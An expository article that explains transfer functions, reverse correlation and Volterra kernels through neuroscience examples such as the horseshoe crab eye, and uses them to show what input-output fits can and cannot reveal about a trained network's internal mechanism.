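# Fitting a linear transfer function to a trained network: what inputs and outputs can and cannot reveal about internal mechanism

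## What a transfer function describes and what it leaves out

A transfer function is a rule that gives a system's output for any input. Neuroscientists use such rules to summarise what a neuron does. They play sounds, show patterns or inject current, record how the cell responds, and fit a rule that predicts the response. They can do this without knowing how the cell produces it. Researchers can also feed inputs to an artificial neural network, record the outputs and fit a simple rule, but it is much less clear how far such a rule can explain why the network behaves as it does.

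Wu, David and Gallant (2006), in *Complete Functional Characterization of Sensory Neurons by System Identification*, treat the neuroscientist's task as regression. The experimenter uses about nine tenths of the recorded stimulus-response pairs to fit a function from stimulus to response, then judges the function by how well it predicts the remaining responses. Physiologists call this function a receptive field, kernel, transducer or transfer function, among other names.

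None of these names refers to anything physical in the cell. In *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*, Meyer, Williamson and colleagues (2017) contrast such functional models with biophysical ones, which describe synapses and the channels that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. They write that the parameters of a functional model "do not reflect physical properties of the biological system". They apply this warning even to models whose stages copy the anatomy of a sensory pathway.

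Engineers call a system a black box when they study it only through its inputs and outputs. The hidden mechanism consists of the system's internal parts, their connections, and the steps by which they turn input into output. A model that matched the system on every possible input would be equivalent to it for prediction but could still have a different mechanism. The neuroscience course *Signals and Systems* draws this distinction at the start.

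### Linear systems

Strictly speaking, only a linear system that does not change over time has a transfer function. Heeger (1997), in *Signals, Linear Systems, and Convolution*, gives the tests for such a system, using a patch of nerve membrane at rest as the example. Doubling the injected current doubles the change in voltage. Injecting two currents together produces the sum of the voltage changes that each would produce alone. Injecting the same pulse a second later produces the same response a second later. Real systems pass these tests only within limits. *The response of the Limulus retina to moving stimuli* reports that the horseshoe crab's retina passes them for light that varies moderately about a mean level.

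A system that passes is very cheap to describe. Give it an impulse, an extremely short pulse of unit size, and record what comes out. That record is the impulse response, h(t). Any other input x(t) amounts to a row of impulses of different sizes, one for each moment, so the output is the sum of the responses to all of them, each scaled and delayed to match:

y(t) = ∫ x(s) h(t − s) ds

One measurement therefore predicts the response to every input, including inputs that nobody has tried.

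The same system can also be described by its response to sine waves. A linear, time-invariant system turns a sine wave into another of the same frequency and can change only its height and timing. The ratio of output height to input height is the gain, and the shift in timing is the phase. The gain and phase at every frequency make up the frequency response. The transfer function H(ω) combines them into one complex number per frequency, whose magnitude is the gain and whose angle is the phase. (ω is the frequency in radians per second, 2π times the frequency in hertz.) One can predict an output by splitting the input into sine waves, multiplying each by H at its frequency, and adding up the results. The impulse response and the transfer function carry the same information, and the Fourier transform converts one into the other. In experiments on vision, a dim flash stands in for the impulse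 and flickering light for the sine wave, as *Temporal vision* explains.

This practice continues. For the 2024 paper *Neural populations within macaque early vestibular pathways are adapted to encode natural self-motion*, researchers recorded brainstem neurons that carry the sense of balance while the stimulus varied as a sine wave. They modelled each cell's firing rate as g·s(t − d) + b, where s is the stimulus, g the gain, d a time shift and b a constant. They first found the time shift that best aligned the stimulus with the response, then estimated g and b by regression. The fit gives three numbers for each cell at each frequency, none of which describes a synapse.

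### A worked example

The simplest useful case is the low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and smooths fast ones away. Its output y chases its input x at a rate proportional to the gap between them:

T · dy/dt = x − y

T is the time constant, which sets how sluggish the filter is. Put in a sine wave of frequency ω, written as the complex exponential exp(iωt), and the output must be H(ω)·exp(iωt). Substituting both into the equation gives iωT·H = 1 − H, and so

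H(ω) = 1/(1 + iωT)

The gain is 1/√(1 + ω²T²). The output lags the input by arctan(ωT) radians, which is a delay of arctan(ωT)/ω seconds.

Let T be 10 milliseconds. At 5 hertz, ωT is about 0.31, so the gain is 0.95 and the delay is 9.7 milliseconds, roughly a twentieth of a cycle. At 100 hertz, ωT is about 6.3 and the gain drops to 0.16. The delay is only 2.2 milliseconds, but a cycle lasts only 10, so the output trails by more than a fifth of a cycle. If the input combines both waves at equal amplitude, the output is mostly the 5 hertz wave.

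Heeger derives this filter for the resting nerve membrane, with T set to 1. A bucket with a hole in the bottom obeys the same equation. In *Lesson_12 Linear filters for 1-D time-series*, a programming exercise for students of behaviour, water pours into the bucket at a varying rate and leaks out in proportion to its depth, just as charge leaks across a membrane in proportion to the voltage. The two transfer functions are identical apart from a fixed scale factor, so nobody could tell from the curve alone whether it came from the bucket or the membrane.

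### Order, loops and a phantom coil

When two low-pass filters are connected in series, the output of the first is the input of the second, so their transfer functions multiply. If the first has a time constant of 10 milliseconds and the second 1 millisecond, their gains at 100 hertz are 0.16 and 0.85, which multiply to 0.13, and their lags are 81 and 32 degrees, which add up to 113. Swapping the filters leaves the overall gain and lag unchanged, because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the product.

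Someone who already knows that the box contains two filters of this type can recover both time constants from the overall transfer function, but not the order of the filters. The course *Linear Systems* uses the ear as a biological example of a series, in which sound passes through the outer ear and its canal, then the small bones of the middle ear, then the cochlea. We know the order of those stages from anatomy, and could not have worked it out from the product of their three transfer functions.

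A transfer function can also leave out feedback loops. Heeger states that any linear system with feedback has the same input-output behaviour as some linear system without it. For example, when the eyes follow a moving bird, the brain works from the slip, which is the difference between the bird's speed and the eye's. If G is the gain from slip to eye speed, the gain from bird speed to eye speed is G/(1 + G). In the course's account G is about 20, so the overall gain is 0.95, and a system with no loop and a gain of 0.95 would track the bird equally well. To measure G itself, experimenters have to break the loop. They temporarily paralyse the eye that sees the target and record the movements of the other eye, which they keep covered.

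A fit can even include a part that the system does not have. Around 1940 the biophysicist Kenneth Cole was passing alternating current along the squid's giant nerve fibre. At low frequencies of a few hundred hertz, the membrane behaved as though it contained an inductance, like a coil of wire, where current builds up slowly because it has to create a magnetic field. Huxley (1996) recalls in the memoir *Kenneth Stewart Cole* that Cole did not think a magnetic field was a reasonable explanation. Cole pointed to other devices that behave like a coil, such as the carbon-filament lamp. Its resistance falls as it warms, so at a steady voltage the current rises gradually without magnetism causing the delay.

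The lamp pointed toward the right explanation. Later experiments and models, which *Strings on a Violin* reviews, showed that the membrane has conductances that change with voltage and can produce the effect. For small disturbances, the membrane's potassium conductance can still be described as an inductance, as *Power spectral analysis of voltage-gated channels in neurons* notes. But finding the mechanism took a different kind of experiment, in which physiologists put electrodes inside the fibre, held the voltage at a chosen level and recorded the current. Hodgkin and Huxley also changed the sodium concentration in the surrounding solution, which let them separate the sodium current from the potassium current.

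Cole had run into a related problem before. In his early measurements on sea-urchin eggs, capacitance fell as frequency rose, and he inferred that ions were building up on either side of the cell surface. When he repeated the work, the effect disappeared. Huxley reports that Cole later suspected the first batches had mixed eggs from different animals, and such eggs vary in size and apparent capacitance. If so, the curve described the mixture of eggs rather than a process occurring in any one of them.

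### What a trained network is

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made of small, similar ones called units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Units form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on many examples. The designers choose the layout and the training procedure, but training sets the final weights, so a network can perform well while its makers have little idea how it works.

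Wu and colleagues include a small network among the models that physiologists fit to neurons:

f(x) = a + wᵀ tanh(b + Uᵀx)

Here x is the list of inputs, U holds the weights into a layer of units, b holds those units' constants, w holds the weights from the units to the output, and a is a final constant. The activation function, tanh, is S-shaped. In that use the network is a model that helps explain the neuron, whereas someone studying a trained network is trying to explain the network itself.

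Without the activation function, the formula is linear apart from the constants. Any number of layers could then be replaced by a single table of weights, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The activation function prevents this. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The ReLU is not additive, since inputs of 3 and −2 give outputs of 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but the combined input of 1 gives an output of 1.

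A network with ReLU units has no transfer function in the strict sense, because only linear, time-invariant systems have one. Such systems cannot produce frequencies that are absent from the input, but two ReLU units can. If one receives x and the other −x, their outputs sum to the absolute value of x. This turns a 5 hertz sine wave into ten humps per second, which contain frequencies that the sine wave did not. Many networks also have no time axis. An image classifier takes one picture and returns one label, so a delay in milliseconds has no meaning there. The linear filter does carry over from neuroscience. It is a set of weights by which a fitted model multiplies its inputs before summing them. It is always possible to fit one to a network, but harder to say what the weights mean.

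### How much an outsider can see

Unlike a neuron, a trained network has all its parts and connections recorded in a file, and anyone who has the file can compute every intermediate value exactly. Most people who study a deployed model must treat it as a black box only because its owner hasn't released the file.

At the most restricted level, an outsider sees only the model's answers, such as a paragraph of text or a decision to approve or refuse a loan. Some owners also release output probabilities, the number that the model attaches to each possible answer. These can show effects that the answers alone do not. If a small change to an application lowers the probability of approval from 0.93 to 0.58, the answer is still "approved", and someone who sees only answers would conclude that the change made no difference. Both levels count as outputs-only access. A researcher with access to the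 weights and internal activity can also read any unit's value, alter it and run the calculation again.

Cole's work on the squid fibre shows why the level matters. When he passed current across the fibre from outside, so much of it flowed through the surrounding salt water and the membrane's own capacitance that, as Huxley explains, the method could not measure the resistance of the resting membrane. Better instruments would not have helped, but Cole and Alan Hodgkin measured the resistance by sending current along the fibre instead.

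### Three questions to keep apart

Whether the fit predicts the network's outputs is the easiest question to test, because it only requires comparing the two on held-out inputs. A fit that predicts well on one collection of inputs may still predict poorly on inputs of a different kind.

A fit identifies internal structure only if the data rule out every other arrangement of parts, apart from harmless relabellings such as numbering the units differently. The fit to the two filters in series does not meet this condition, even though its predictions are perfect. There are formal results on how widely such failures occur.

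Whether the fit gives the reason for a behaviour is a separate question from whether it reveals the network's structure. A reason here is whatever the output depended on, so that changing it alone would have changed the output. Knowing the structure is not always enough to find the reason. If a bank published every weight in its lending model, a rejected applicant would still not know why the model turned them down. The full structure is not always necessary either, since changing only the income on the application might show that the decision depended on it.

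People often predict things correctly without knowing why they happen. Suppose a café closes early on wet days. A neighbour predicts that whenever it rains at noon, the café will be locked by three, and is right every day for a year. The owner might be closing because wet days bring too few customers, or because she cycles home and hates doing it in the rain after dark. The neighbour's record of weather and closing times would look the same in both cases. The neighbour would learn more by offering her a lift home one wet afternoon and seeing whether she still closes early than by recording closing times for another year.

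## What a linear fit to a nonlinear system measures

Fitting a linear filter to a nonlinear system using Gaussian inputs gives weights that are averages of the system's slope over those inputs. The filter can predict most of the output even when several very different mechanisms could have produced it.

### The best linear approximation

Let x be a list of inputs and f(x) the system's output. A linear model predicts a + b·x, where a is a constant and b·x is the output of a linear filter with weights b. The best linear approximation is the choice of a and b that minimises the mean squared error,

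E[(f(x) − a − b·x)²]

E stands for the average over some stated distribution of inputs. At the minimum, the derivative of the error with respect to a is zero, which makes a = E[f(x)] − b·E[x]. The derivative with respect to each weight is also zero, which means that the leftover errors have no correlation with any input. Written out, that condition is Cov(x, f(x)) = Cov(x)·b, and so

b = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x))

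Cov(x, f(x)) lists how strongly each input varies with the output, and Cov(x) lists how the inputs vary with one another. Multiplying by the inverse of Cov(x) corrects for covariance with the output that an input has only because it is correlated with other inputs. Suppose the output equals x1, and x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1, both with variance 1. The covariances with the output are then 1 and 0.8, so x2 looks important even though it has no effect. Multiplying by the inverse gives the correct weights, 1 and 0.

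This derivation doesn't require f to be linear. For signals that vary in time, the same formula divides the cross-spectrum of input and output by the spectrum of the input at each frequency. The result is a transfer function, even though a nonlinear system doesn't strictly have one. Schoukens and Tiels (2016), in *Identification of Block-Oriented Nonlinear Systems starting from Linear Approximations*, point out that the part of the output the fit misses is uncorrelated with the input but not independent of it. This part can look like noise even when the input determines it entirely.

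### Reverse correlation

Physiologists often compute this fit by reverse correlation. They present random noise to a neuron and record the input just before each spike (a brief electrical pulse). The average of these inputs over many spikes is called the spike-triggered average.

*A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) describes the procedure for retinal cells. The stimulus is a flickering checkerboard. For each frame, a computer draws every square's brightness from a bell curve, independently of the other squares and of the previous frame. If the display has 256 pixels in three colours and refreshes 75 times a second, and the cell's response depends on the last 200 milliseconds, then each input covers 15 frames and contains 256 × 3 × 15 = 11,520 numbers.

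For independent inputs with mean zero and variance σ², the spike-triggered average is proportional to the best linear approximation, b. The covariance matrix of these inputs is σ² times the identity, so the formula for b reduces to E[x·f(x)]/σ², where f(x) is the number of spikes. The spike-triggered average is E[x·f(x)]/E[f(x)], so the two differ only in scale.

For one cell in a macaque's retina, the average showed a small patch of the screen brightening, with a faint darkening around it, and it faded out about 200 milliseconds before the spike. Chichilnisky then plotted the cell's firing rate against the filter's output. The curve bent upwards, so the cell was not linear. For another cell, the filter and curve together predicted the response to a tenth presentation of the same flicker with a typical error of 0.384 spikes per 15-millisecond interval. Averaging the responses to the nine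 earlier presentations gave an error of 0.382, so the model predicted the response almost as well as repeated measurements did.

### Why Gaussian noise recovers the filter

Chichilnisky's model, f(x) = g(w·x), is a linear filter w followed by a static nonlinearity g, whose output depends only on its current input. A linear fit can recover w even when g is unknown because of Stein's lemma, a property of the Gaussian distribution.

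Let z have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density φ(z) is proportional to exp(−z²/2), and differentiating gives φ′(z) = −zφ(z). Integration by parts then turns a correlation into an average slope:

E[z·g(z)] = ∫ z g(z) φ(z) dz = −∫ g(z) φ′(z) dz = ∫ g′(z) φ(z) dz = E[g′(z)]

The boundary terms vanish because φ decays quickly, provided g doesn't grow too fast. A kink like a ReLU's doesn't affect the result, since it is a single point.

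With several Gaussian inputs, the same argument gives Cov(x, f(x)) = Cov(x)·E[∇f(x)], where ∇f(x) lists the slope of the output with respect to each input. Putting this into the formula for b cancels the covariance table:

b = E[∇f(x)]

For f(x) = g(w·x), the slope with respect to each input is that input's weight times g′(w·x). Therefore

b = w · E[g′(w·x)]

The curve g multiplies every weight by the same number, its average slope, so their proportions stay the same. Engineers call this Bussgang's theorem. *Crosscorrelation Functions of Amplitude-Distorted Gaussian Signals* (Bussgang, 1952) proved it for electrical signals passing through devices such as amplifiers that clip the peaks. However severe the clipping, the signal's correlation with another, undistorted signal keeps its shape and changes only in size. Bussgang suggested that a machine for correlating two signals could clip one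 of them on purpose, because switching a signal on and off is easier than multiplying continuously. His table of multipliers includes 0.5 for a rectifier equivalent to a ReLU, whose slope is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the other half.

Chichilnisky reaches the same proportions by symmetry. Every stimulus has an equally likely mirror image across the line along w. Both have the same value of w·x, so they produce the same average response, and adding them cancels their components perpendicular to w. The argument holds for any stimulus distribution that is the same in every direction. It cannot determine the size of w, because doubling w and halving the sensitivity of g gives identical predictions.

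Both arguments assume that g has no memory. The leaky bucket from the previous section violates this assumption if it tips over and empties whenever it fills. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, a standard simple model of a neuron, works this way. Fairhall reports in *What causes a neuron to spike?* that ordinary reverse correlation does not recover the model's known computation.

### When the average slope is zero

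The slope of f(x) = x² is 2x, which averages to zero when x is Gaussian with mean zero. The best linear approximation is then a flat line that explains none of the variance, although x completely determines the output. The same is true of the product x1·x2 of two independent inputs of this kind, because its slopes with respect to x1 and x2 are x2 and x1, which both average to zero.

In *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006) simulated a "complex cell", a type of neuron found in the visual cortex. Their model squares the outputs of two filters and adds them. They gave it 50,000 random stimuli and recorded 4,298 spikes. The average stimulus before a spike was close to zero, with no visible pattern, because any pattern and its photographic negative were equally likely to trigger a spike and so cancelled in the average. From this average alone, an investigator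 could have wrongly concluded that the cell did not respond to the stimuli.

The slope of a linear fit depends on both the function and the distribution of its inputs. For example, a least-squares line fitted to x² has slope 0 when x is distributed symmetrically around 0, but slope 2 when x is distributed symmetrically around 1.

### One hidden layer

Now take a network with one layer of ReLU units between input and output. Unit k has incoming weights w_k, a constant d_k and an outgoing weight v_k, and the network computes

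f(x) = c + Σ v_k ReLU(w_k·x + d_k)

The average slope of a sum is the sum of the average slopes. The average slope of a ReLU is the share of inputs that switch it on. Call that share p_k. Under Gaussian inputs, the best linear approximation is

b = Σ v_k p_k w_k

The fit adds up the units' incoming weight vectors, each scaled by the unit's outgoing weight and by how often the unit is on. The individual terms can't be recovered from this sum, because with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, the first layer contains 5,000 weights but the fit returns only 100 numbers. Some units can also cancel out. For example, the two units that together compute the absolute value of x have incoming weights of 1 and −1, and each is on half the time, so their contributions of 0.5 and −0.5 sum to zero.

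The sum can also resemble a part that the network doesn't have. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell with four filters, each tuned to stripes at a different angle. The model discarded negative filter outputs, squared the positive ones and added the results. The spike-triggered average was the average of the four filters. It was a round spot with a surround of opposite sign and no preferred angle, unlike any filter in the model. Schwartz and colleagues therefore warn against treating recovered filters as physical mechanisms.

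### Two networks with the same slopes

A pair of very small networks makes the problem concrete. Network A gives each input its own unit, and network B adds the inputs before a single unit:

A(x) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)

B(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2)

Let x1 and x2 be independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. In A, each unit is on half the time, so both slopes are 0.5. In B, the one unit has incoming weights of 1 and 1 and is also on half the time, so both slopes are again 0.5.

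The variance explained, which is the share of the output's variance that the fit predicts, is also the same for A and B. A ReLU with a unit-variance input has an output variance of 0.34. A adds two independent ReLU outputs, so its output variance is 0.68. B has one unit, but its input has variance 2, which doubles the output variance to 0.68. The linear fit has variance 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 in both cases, so it explains 0.5/0.68, or about 73%, of the output variance.

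| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted slopes | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Fitted constant | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Variance explained | 73% | 73% |
| Output at (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Output at (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

The fits differ only in their constants, and that difference is weak evidence about internal mechanism. Adding 0.23 to B's output would make the constants equal without changing how B combines its inputs.

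The networks agree when x1 and x2 have the same sign and disagree when the signs are opposite, as they are for half of all inputs. Suppose they score loan applications, with x1 as income and x2 as savings, both measured in standard deviations from the average. An applicant with high income and low savings, at (1, −1), scores 1 from A and 0 from B. Raising the savings to average would lift B's score to 1 and leave A's unchanged. The linear fit gives savings a weight of 0.5 in both networks, even though low savings reduced this applicant's score only in B.

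A small piece of algebra shows where the difference went. Since ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2,

A(x) = (x1 + x2)/2 + (|x1| + |x2|)/2

B(x) = (x1 + x2)/2 + |x1 + x2|/2

The networks have identical linear parts and differ only in their absolute-value terms, which don't change when both inputs reverse sign. As long as every input is exactly as likely as its negative, a linear fit gives these terms no slope, for the same reason that it gives none to x². The fitted slopes for A and B therefore both stay at 0.5, even with more data or with larger or correlated inputs.

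### The same mechanism with different fits

The same system can produce many different linear fits, depending on its inputs. For example, if the system is f(x) = x³ and the input is Gaussian with mean zero, the curve's slope at x is 3x², which averages to three times the input's variance. The fitted slope is therefore 3 when the variance is 1 and 12 when the variance is 4.

For a single ReLU whose input is Gaussian with variance 1, the fitted slope is the probability that the input is positive. It is 0.16 when the input's mean is −1, 0.50 when the mean is 0, and 0.84 when the mean is 1. The ReLU is the same in all three cases, but someone who saw only the slopes could conclude that it had become about five times as sensitive.

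The linear fit depends on the shape of the input distribution as well as its mean and variance. If the input to x³ is always either 1 or −1, then x³ equals x, and a line with slope 1 predicts every output perfectly. An investigator who tried only those two values would have no sign that the system was cubic. *The identification of nonlinear biological systems* (1990), a review of methods for fitting nonlinear models, contains a related warning that a well-known test for nonlinearity cannot prove that a system is linear.

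With non-Gaussian inputs, even the proportions of the fitted weights can be wrong. Suppose a system computes 3·x1 + x2 and then clips the result to between −1 and 1. On each trial, the investigator sets one input to 1 or −1 and leaves the other at zero. Either input alone reaches the limit, so the fitted weights are 1 and 1, and the fit is again perfect on every trial. With Gaussian noise as input, the fit would have recovered the ratio of three to one. Schwartz and colleagues found distortions of this kind, which more data does not remove, in simulations of a single filter followed by an S-shaped curve. Stimuli with one active element at a time biased the estimate towards one of the axes, and uniformly distributed noise biased it towards a corner.

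This is awkward because many neurons respond weakly to noise and strongly to natural sounds or scenes, which are far from Gaussian. In *Estimating spatio-temporal receptive fields of auditory and visual neurons from their responses*, Theunissen, David and colleagues (2001) use the full formula for b. Its inverse covariance table corrects for the correlations in natural stimuli but cannot make the stimuli Gaussian. The filters they estimated from natural and synthetic stimuli were similar but differed systematically, and they suggest that the differences may matter for how the neurons work. They could be right, but a fixed curve averaged over different inputs would also produce differences, as the single ReLU does.

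Trained networks present the same problem. If an image classifier was trained on photographs, a fit to its responses to Gaussian noise describes its average slope on images it would never receive in use. A fit to its responses to photographs describes more relevant behaviour, but Stein's lemma no longer guarantees that the fitted weights equal the average slope.

Changing the inputs can also help distinguish A from B. If the two inputs have means of 1 and −1, A's first unit is on 84% of the time and its second 16%, so the fitted slopes are 0.84 and 0.16. B's slopes both remain 0.5 because the sum of its inputs still has mean zero. A's slopes can vary separately, but B's are equal for any Gaussian inputs because B has only one weight vector.

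In *Parametric identification of parallel Wiener-Hammerstein systems*, Schoukens, Marconato and colleagues (2017) use linear fits to identify systems with several parallel branches, each consisting of a filter, a nonlinear curve and a second filter. The best linear approximation of such a system is the sum of the branches' linear parts, each multiplied by a gain that depends on the inputs. They fit the system at several input strengths and offsets, and estimate the number of branches by counting the independent ways the fits vary. A branch whose curve is symmetric about the average of its input contributes nothing to the fit, so they advise trying other offsets. Even then, the system can be divided into branches in infinitely many ways that give the same input-output behavior, each mixing the original filters differently.

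### Adding products of inputs

Another way to learn more is to fit a richer model. The mathematician Vito Volterra extended the linear description in 1887 by adding products of inputs:

f(x) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ xᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ + Σ hᵢⱼₖ xᵢ xⱼ xₖ + …

The weights on the products of pairs, hᵢⱼ, make up the second-order kernel. *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression* (Franz and Schölkopf, 2006) describes the expansion as a Taylor series with memory, since the inputs can include past values of a signal. Norbert Wiener later rearranged the terms so that, under Gaussian noise, each order is uncorrelated with the others. For example, the second-order term for a single input becomes x² − 1 instead of x². An investigator can then measure one order at a time by averaging the output multiplied by the matching product of inputs.

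The second-order kernel separates A from B. Applying Stein's lemma twice shows that each entry is half the average second derivative of the output. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so its average second derivative equals the density of its input at that point. The density is 0.40 for each unit in A and 0.28 for the unit in B, whose input is more spread out. To second order, then,

A(x) ≈ 0.80 + 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.20(x1² − 1) + 0.20(x2² − 1)

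B(x) ≈ 0.56 + 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.14(x1² − 1) + 0.14(x2² − 1) + 0.28·x1·x2

Only B has a product term, so the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. A processes each input separately and then adds the results. The overall scores would not have revealed this difference, because both second-order models explain about 97% of the variance. At (1, −1), the models predict 0.80 for A and 0.28 for B, while the true outputs are 1 and 0. Physiologists have developed tests of internal structure based on differences between kernels.

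Schwartz and colleagues use closely related information for neurons. They measure how widely the stimuli that preceded spikes spread in each direction and compare that with the spread of all the stimuli. For the simulated complex cell, the average of the stimuli that preceded spikes was blank, but two directions stood out in this comparison. They defined the same plane as the model's two filters, but were not necessarily the filters themselves.

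The squared terms in A, x1² + x2², equal half of (x1 + x2)² plus half of (x1 − x2)². Two squaring units that each receive one input therefore have the same second-order kernel as two that receive the sum and difference, each divided by √2. Berkes and Wiskott (2006) show in *Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields* that a second-order description determines the equivalent network only up to an orthogonal transformation of its first-layer units, that is, a rotation or reflection of their weights.

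Higher orders would add more information, but the number of coefficients soon becomes unmanageable. With m inputs, the kernel of order n has mⁿ entries. Many are duplicates, since x1·x2 is the same as x2·x1, and removing them leaves (n + m − 1)!/(n!(m − 1)!). For 256 inputs, the size of a grey image 16 pixels square, the counts are:

| Order | Distinct coefficients |
|---|---|
| 1 | 256 |
| 2 | 32,896 |
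| 3 | 2,829,056 |
| 4 | about 183 million |
| 5 | about 9.5 billion |

The second-order terms alone would need 66 million coefficients for Chichilnisky's checkerboard, which has 11,520 numbers. Schwartz and colleagues note that even an ordinary S-shaped curve can take many orders to describe. Franz and Schölkopf add that measuring kernels by correlation typically requires tens of thousands of input-output pairs. Because the method minimises average error over the noise, its predictions can be drastically wrong for inputs that the noise rarely produces.

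Franz and Schölkopf reduced the computation by using polynomial kernel regression, which fits a polynomial without calculating its coefficients explicitly. It compares each new input with the recorded examples, so the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of examples and not on the order of the polynomial. This makes high-order models practical to fit, but when there are fewer examples than coefficients, many different polynomials still match the examples equally well, and the regression returns only one of them.

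## Linear fits to neurons in the horseshoe crab eye and the auditory cortex

In 1978 physiologists measured the transfer function of the horseshoe crab's eye and used it to predict very accurately how the eye would respond to patterns moving across it. The fit alone did not reveal how the eye worked. The physiologists could connect it to a mechanism only because earlier experimenters had put electrodes into the cells. In the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sound, linear fits usually account for less than half of a neuron's repeatable response.

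### Measuring the crab's eye

The horseshoe crab, *Limulus*, has compound eyes, each about 40 light-collecting units (ommatidia) wide. Each ommatidium collects light from its own direction and sends impulses along its own fibre of the optic nerve. The ommatidia also inhibit one another, so each fires less when its neighbours fire more.

Brodie (1979) describes the procedure in *Analysis and Synthesis of the Dynamic Response of Retinal Neurons*. The experimenters cut a hole in a living crab's shell, teased the optic nerve apart until they had a strand with one working fibre, and laid the strand on an electrode. They glued a bundle of optical fibres to the eye to carry the picture from an oscilloscope screen.

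The picture was a grating, a row of light and dark stripes whose brightness followed a sine wave across the eye. The stripes stayed in place and flickered, so that the light ones darkened as the dark ones lightened. The experimenters used eight spatial frequencies, from 0.1 to 32 cycles across the width of the eye.

The flicker was a sum of eight sine waves between 0.1 and 17 hertz, because testing one rate at a time would have been slow. A linear system returns each wave at its own frequency, so a single recording gives the gain and phase at all eight. Because no frequency in the set was double another, a response at a doubled frequency would have been a sign of nonlinearity, like the ten humps per second that two ReLUs make from a 5 hertz wave. The mixture also kept the fibre from synchronising its firing to a single rhythm, as nerve cells tend to do.

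The experimenters combined eight spatial frequencies with eight flicker rates to make 64 stimuli. A gain and a phase for each gave them 128 numbers to describe the eye. They showed each stimulus for a minute, then left the eye in the dark for a minute and a half. The experiment usually lasted at least six hours.

### Predicting moving patterns

Between the gratings, the experimenters showed the same eye other patterns moving at a constant speed. A moving pattern is a sum of moving gratings, and each grating makes the light at every point on the eye flicker at a rate equal to the grating's spatial frequency times its speed. A grating with 4 cycles per eye width flickers at 0.12 hertz when it moves at 0.03 eye widths per second, and at 0.96 hertz when it moves eight times as fast. To predict the response, the experimenters multiplied each grating by the transfer function at its spatial frequency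 and flicker rate, then added up the results.

*The response of the Limulus retina to moving stimuli* calls the calculation parameter-free because the researchers adjusted nothing to make the predictions match the recordings. They did have to interpolate between the frequencies they had measured and extrapolate beyond them. They also took the fibre's average firing rate, and its slow drift during each minute, from the recordings, so the transfer function predicted only the variation around that average.

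One of the patterns was a bright edge. The fibre's firing slowed before the edge arrived, because the light had already reached the neighbours that inhibit it. When the edge reached the fibre's own ommatidium, the fibre fired a burst, which at the higher speeds reached more than three times its average rate. The predictions matched the size of the burst and the timing of the dip before it, and they also worked for an irregular pattern shaped like a row of buildings. One sickly crab had feeble reflexes and almost no inhibition between ommatidia, and its own transfer function predicted its abnormal responses just as well.

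The linear prediction failed most clearly when a dark edge crossed the eye quickly. The predicted rate fell below zero, but a fibre cannot fire a negative number of impulses, so the recorded rate levelled off. The recorded rate also lacked the small overshoot that the linear theory predicted next.

### Why small variations kept the eye linear

Brodie, Knight and Ratliff, in *The Spatiotemporal Transfer Function of the Limulus Lateral Eye*, start from an older equation for the eye under steady light. For ommatidium m, it is

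rₘ = eₘ − κrₘ − Σ kₘₙ (rₙ − tₘₙ)₊

Here rₘ is the firing rate and eₘ is the excitation from light. The term κrₘ is self-inhibition, the reduction in an ommatidium's firing caused by its own impulses. The sum is the inhibition from its neighbours, where each connection has a strength kₘₙ and a threshold tₘₙ. The small plus sign turns a negative value in the brackets into zero, as a ReLU does. The eye is therefore a nonlinear network with a ReLU on every connection between neighbours.

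The eye behaved linearly because the experimenters kept all those ReLUs switched on. They used contrasts of no more than 35%, so the brightest point was at most about twice as bright as the dimmest. At a suitable average brightness, all the ommatidia keep firing above their neighbours' thresholds, so every bracket stays positive and passes its value unchanged. Measuring each rate from its own average then removes the thresholds from the equation.

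Small variations in light also make the eye's response closer to linear. The response to steady light is roughly logarithmic over many orders of magnitude, but a short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight. Inhibition grows stronger when the inhibited cell is more excited, but Brodie and colleagues left out this known nonlinearity because it did not seem to matter under their conditions.

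However, the transfer function gives no information about the thresholds. Two eyes with quite different thresholds would have the same transfer function, as long as both kept firing above them. They would respond differently to a deep shadow, but nobody could have predicted that difference from their responses to gratings.

### The model and its parts

Brodie and colleagues then asked which processes could produce the transfer function they had measured. In their model, light of intensity I produces a voltage G·I inside the cell. Inhibition from the neighbours subtracts T·k·r, where r is the firing rate, T describes how the inhibition develops over time and k describes how it spreads across the eye. An encoder, E, converts the remaining voltage into impulses:

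r = E(G·I − T·k·r)

Since r appears on both sides, this is a feedback loop. Solving for r/I gives EG/(1 + ETk), which has the same form as the equation for eyes following a bird. Two more factors, for blur and overall scale, complete the model:

F(ξ, ω) = M · P(ξ) · E(ω) · G(ω) / (1 + E(ω) · T(ω) · k(ξ))

F is the transfer function, ξ is the spatial frequency and ω is the flicker frequency.

| Factor | What it describes | Where its form came from |
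|---|---|---|
| P | Blurring of the picture before it reaches the receptors | An assumed bell curve, with a width close to what the eye's anatomy suggests |
| G | Conversion of light into voltage | Electrodes inside cells of eyes removed from the animal |
| E | Conversion of voltage into impulses, including self-inhibition | A simplified impulse generator, plus voltages recorded inside cells after an impulse |
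| T | Time course of inhibition between neighbours | Recordings from a cell during electrical stimulation of its neighbours' nerve fibres |
| k | Strength of inhibition at each distance | Direct measurements of inhibition between ommatidia |
| M | Overall scale | Adjusted to fit, with no physiological meaning |

Together, the factors contain about 20 adjustable numbers. With these set, the model closely reproduced the measured transfer function, and its predictions for moving edges were almost the same as those from the raw measurements.

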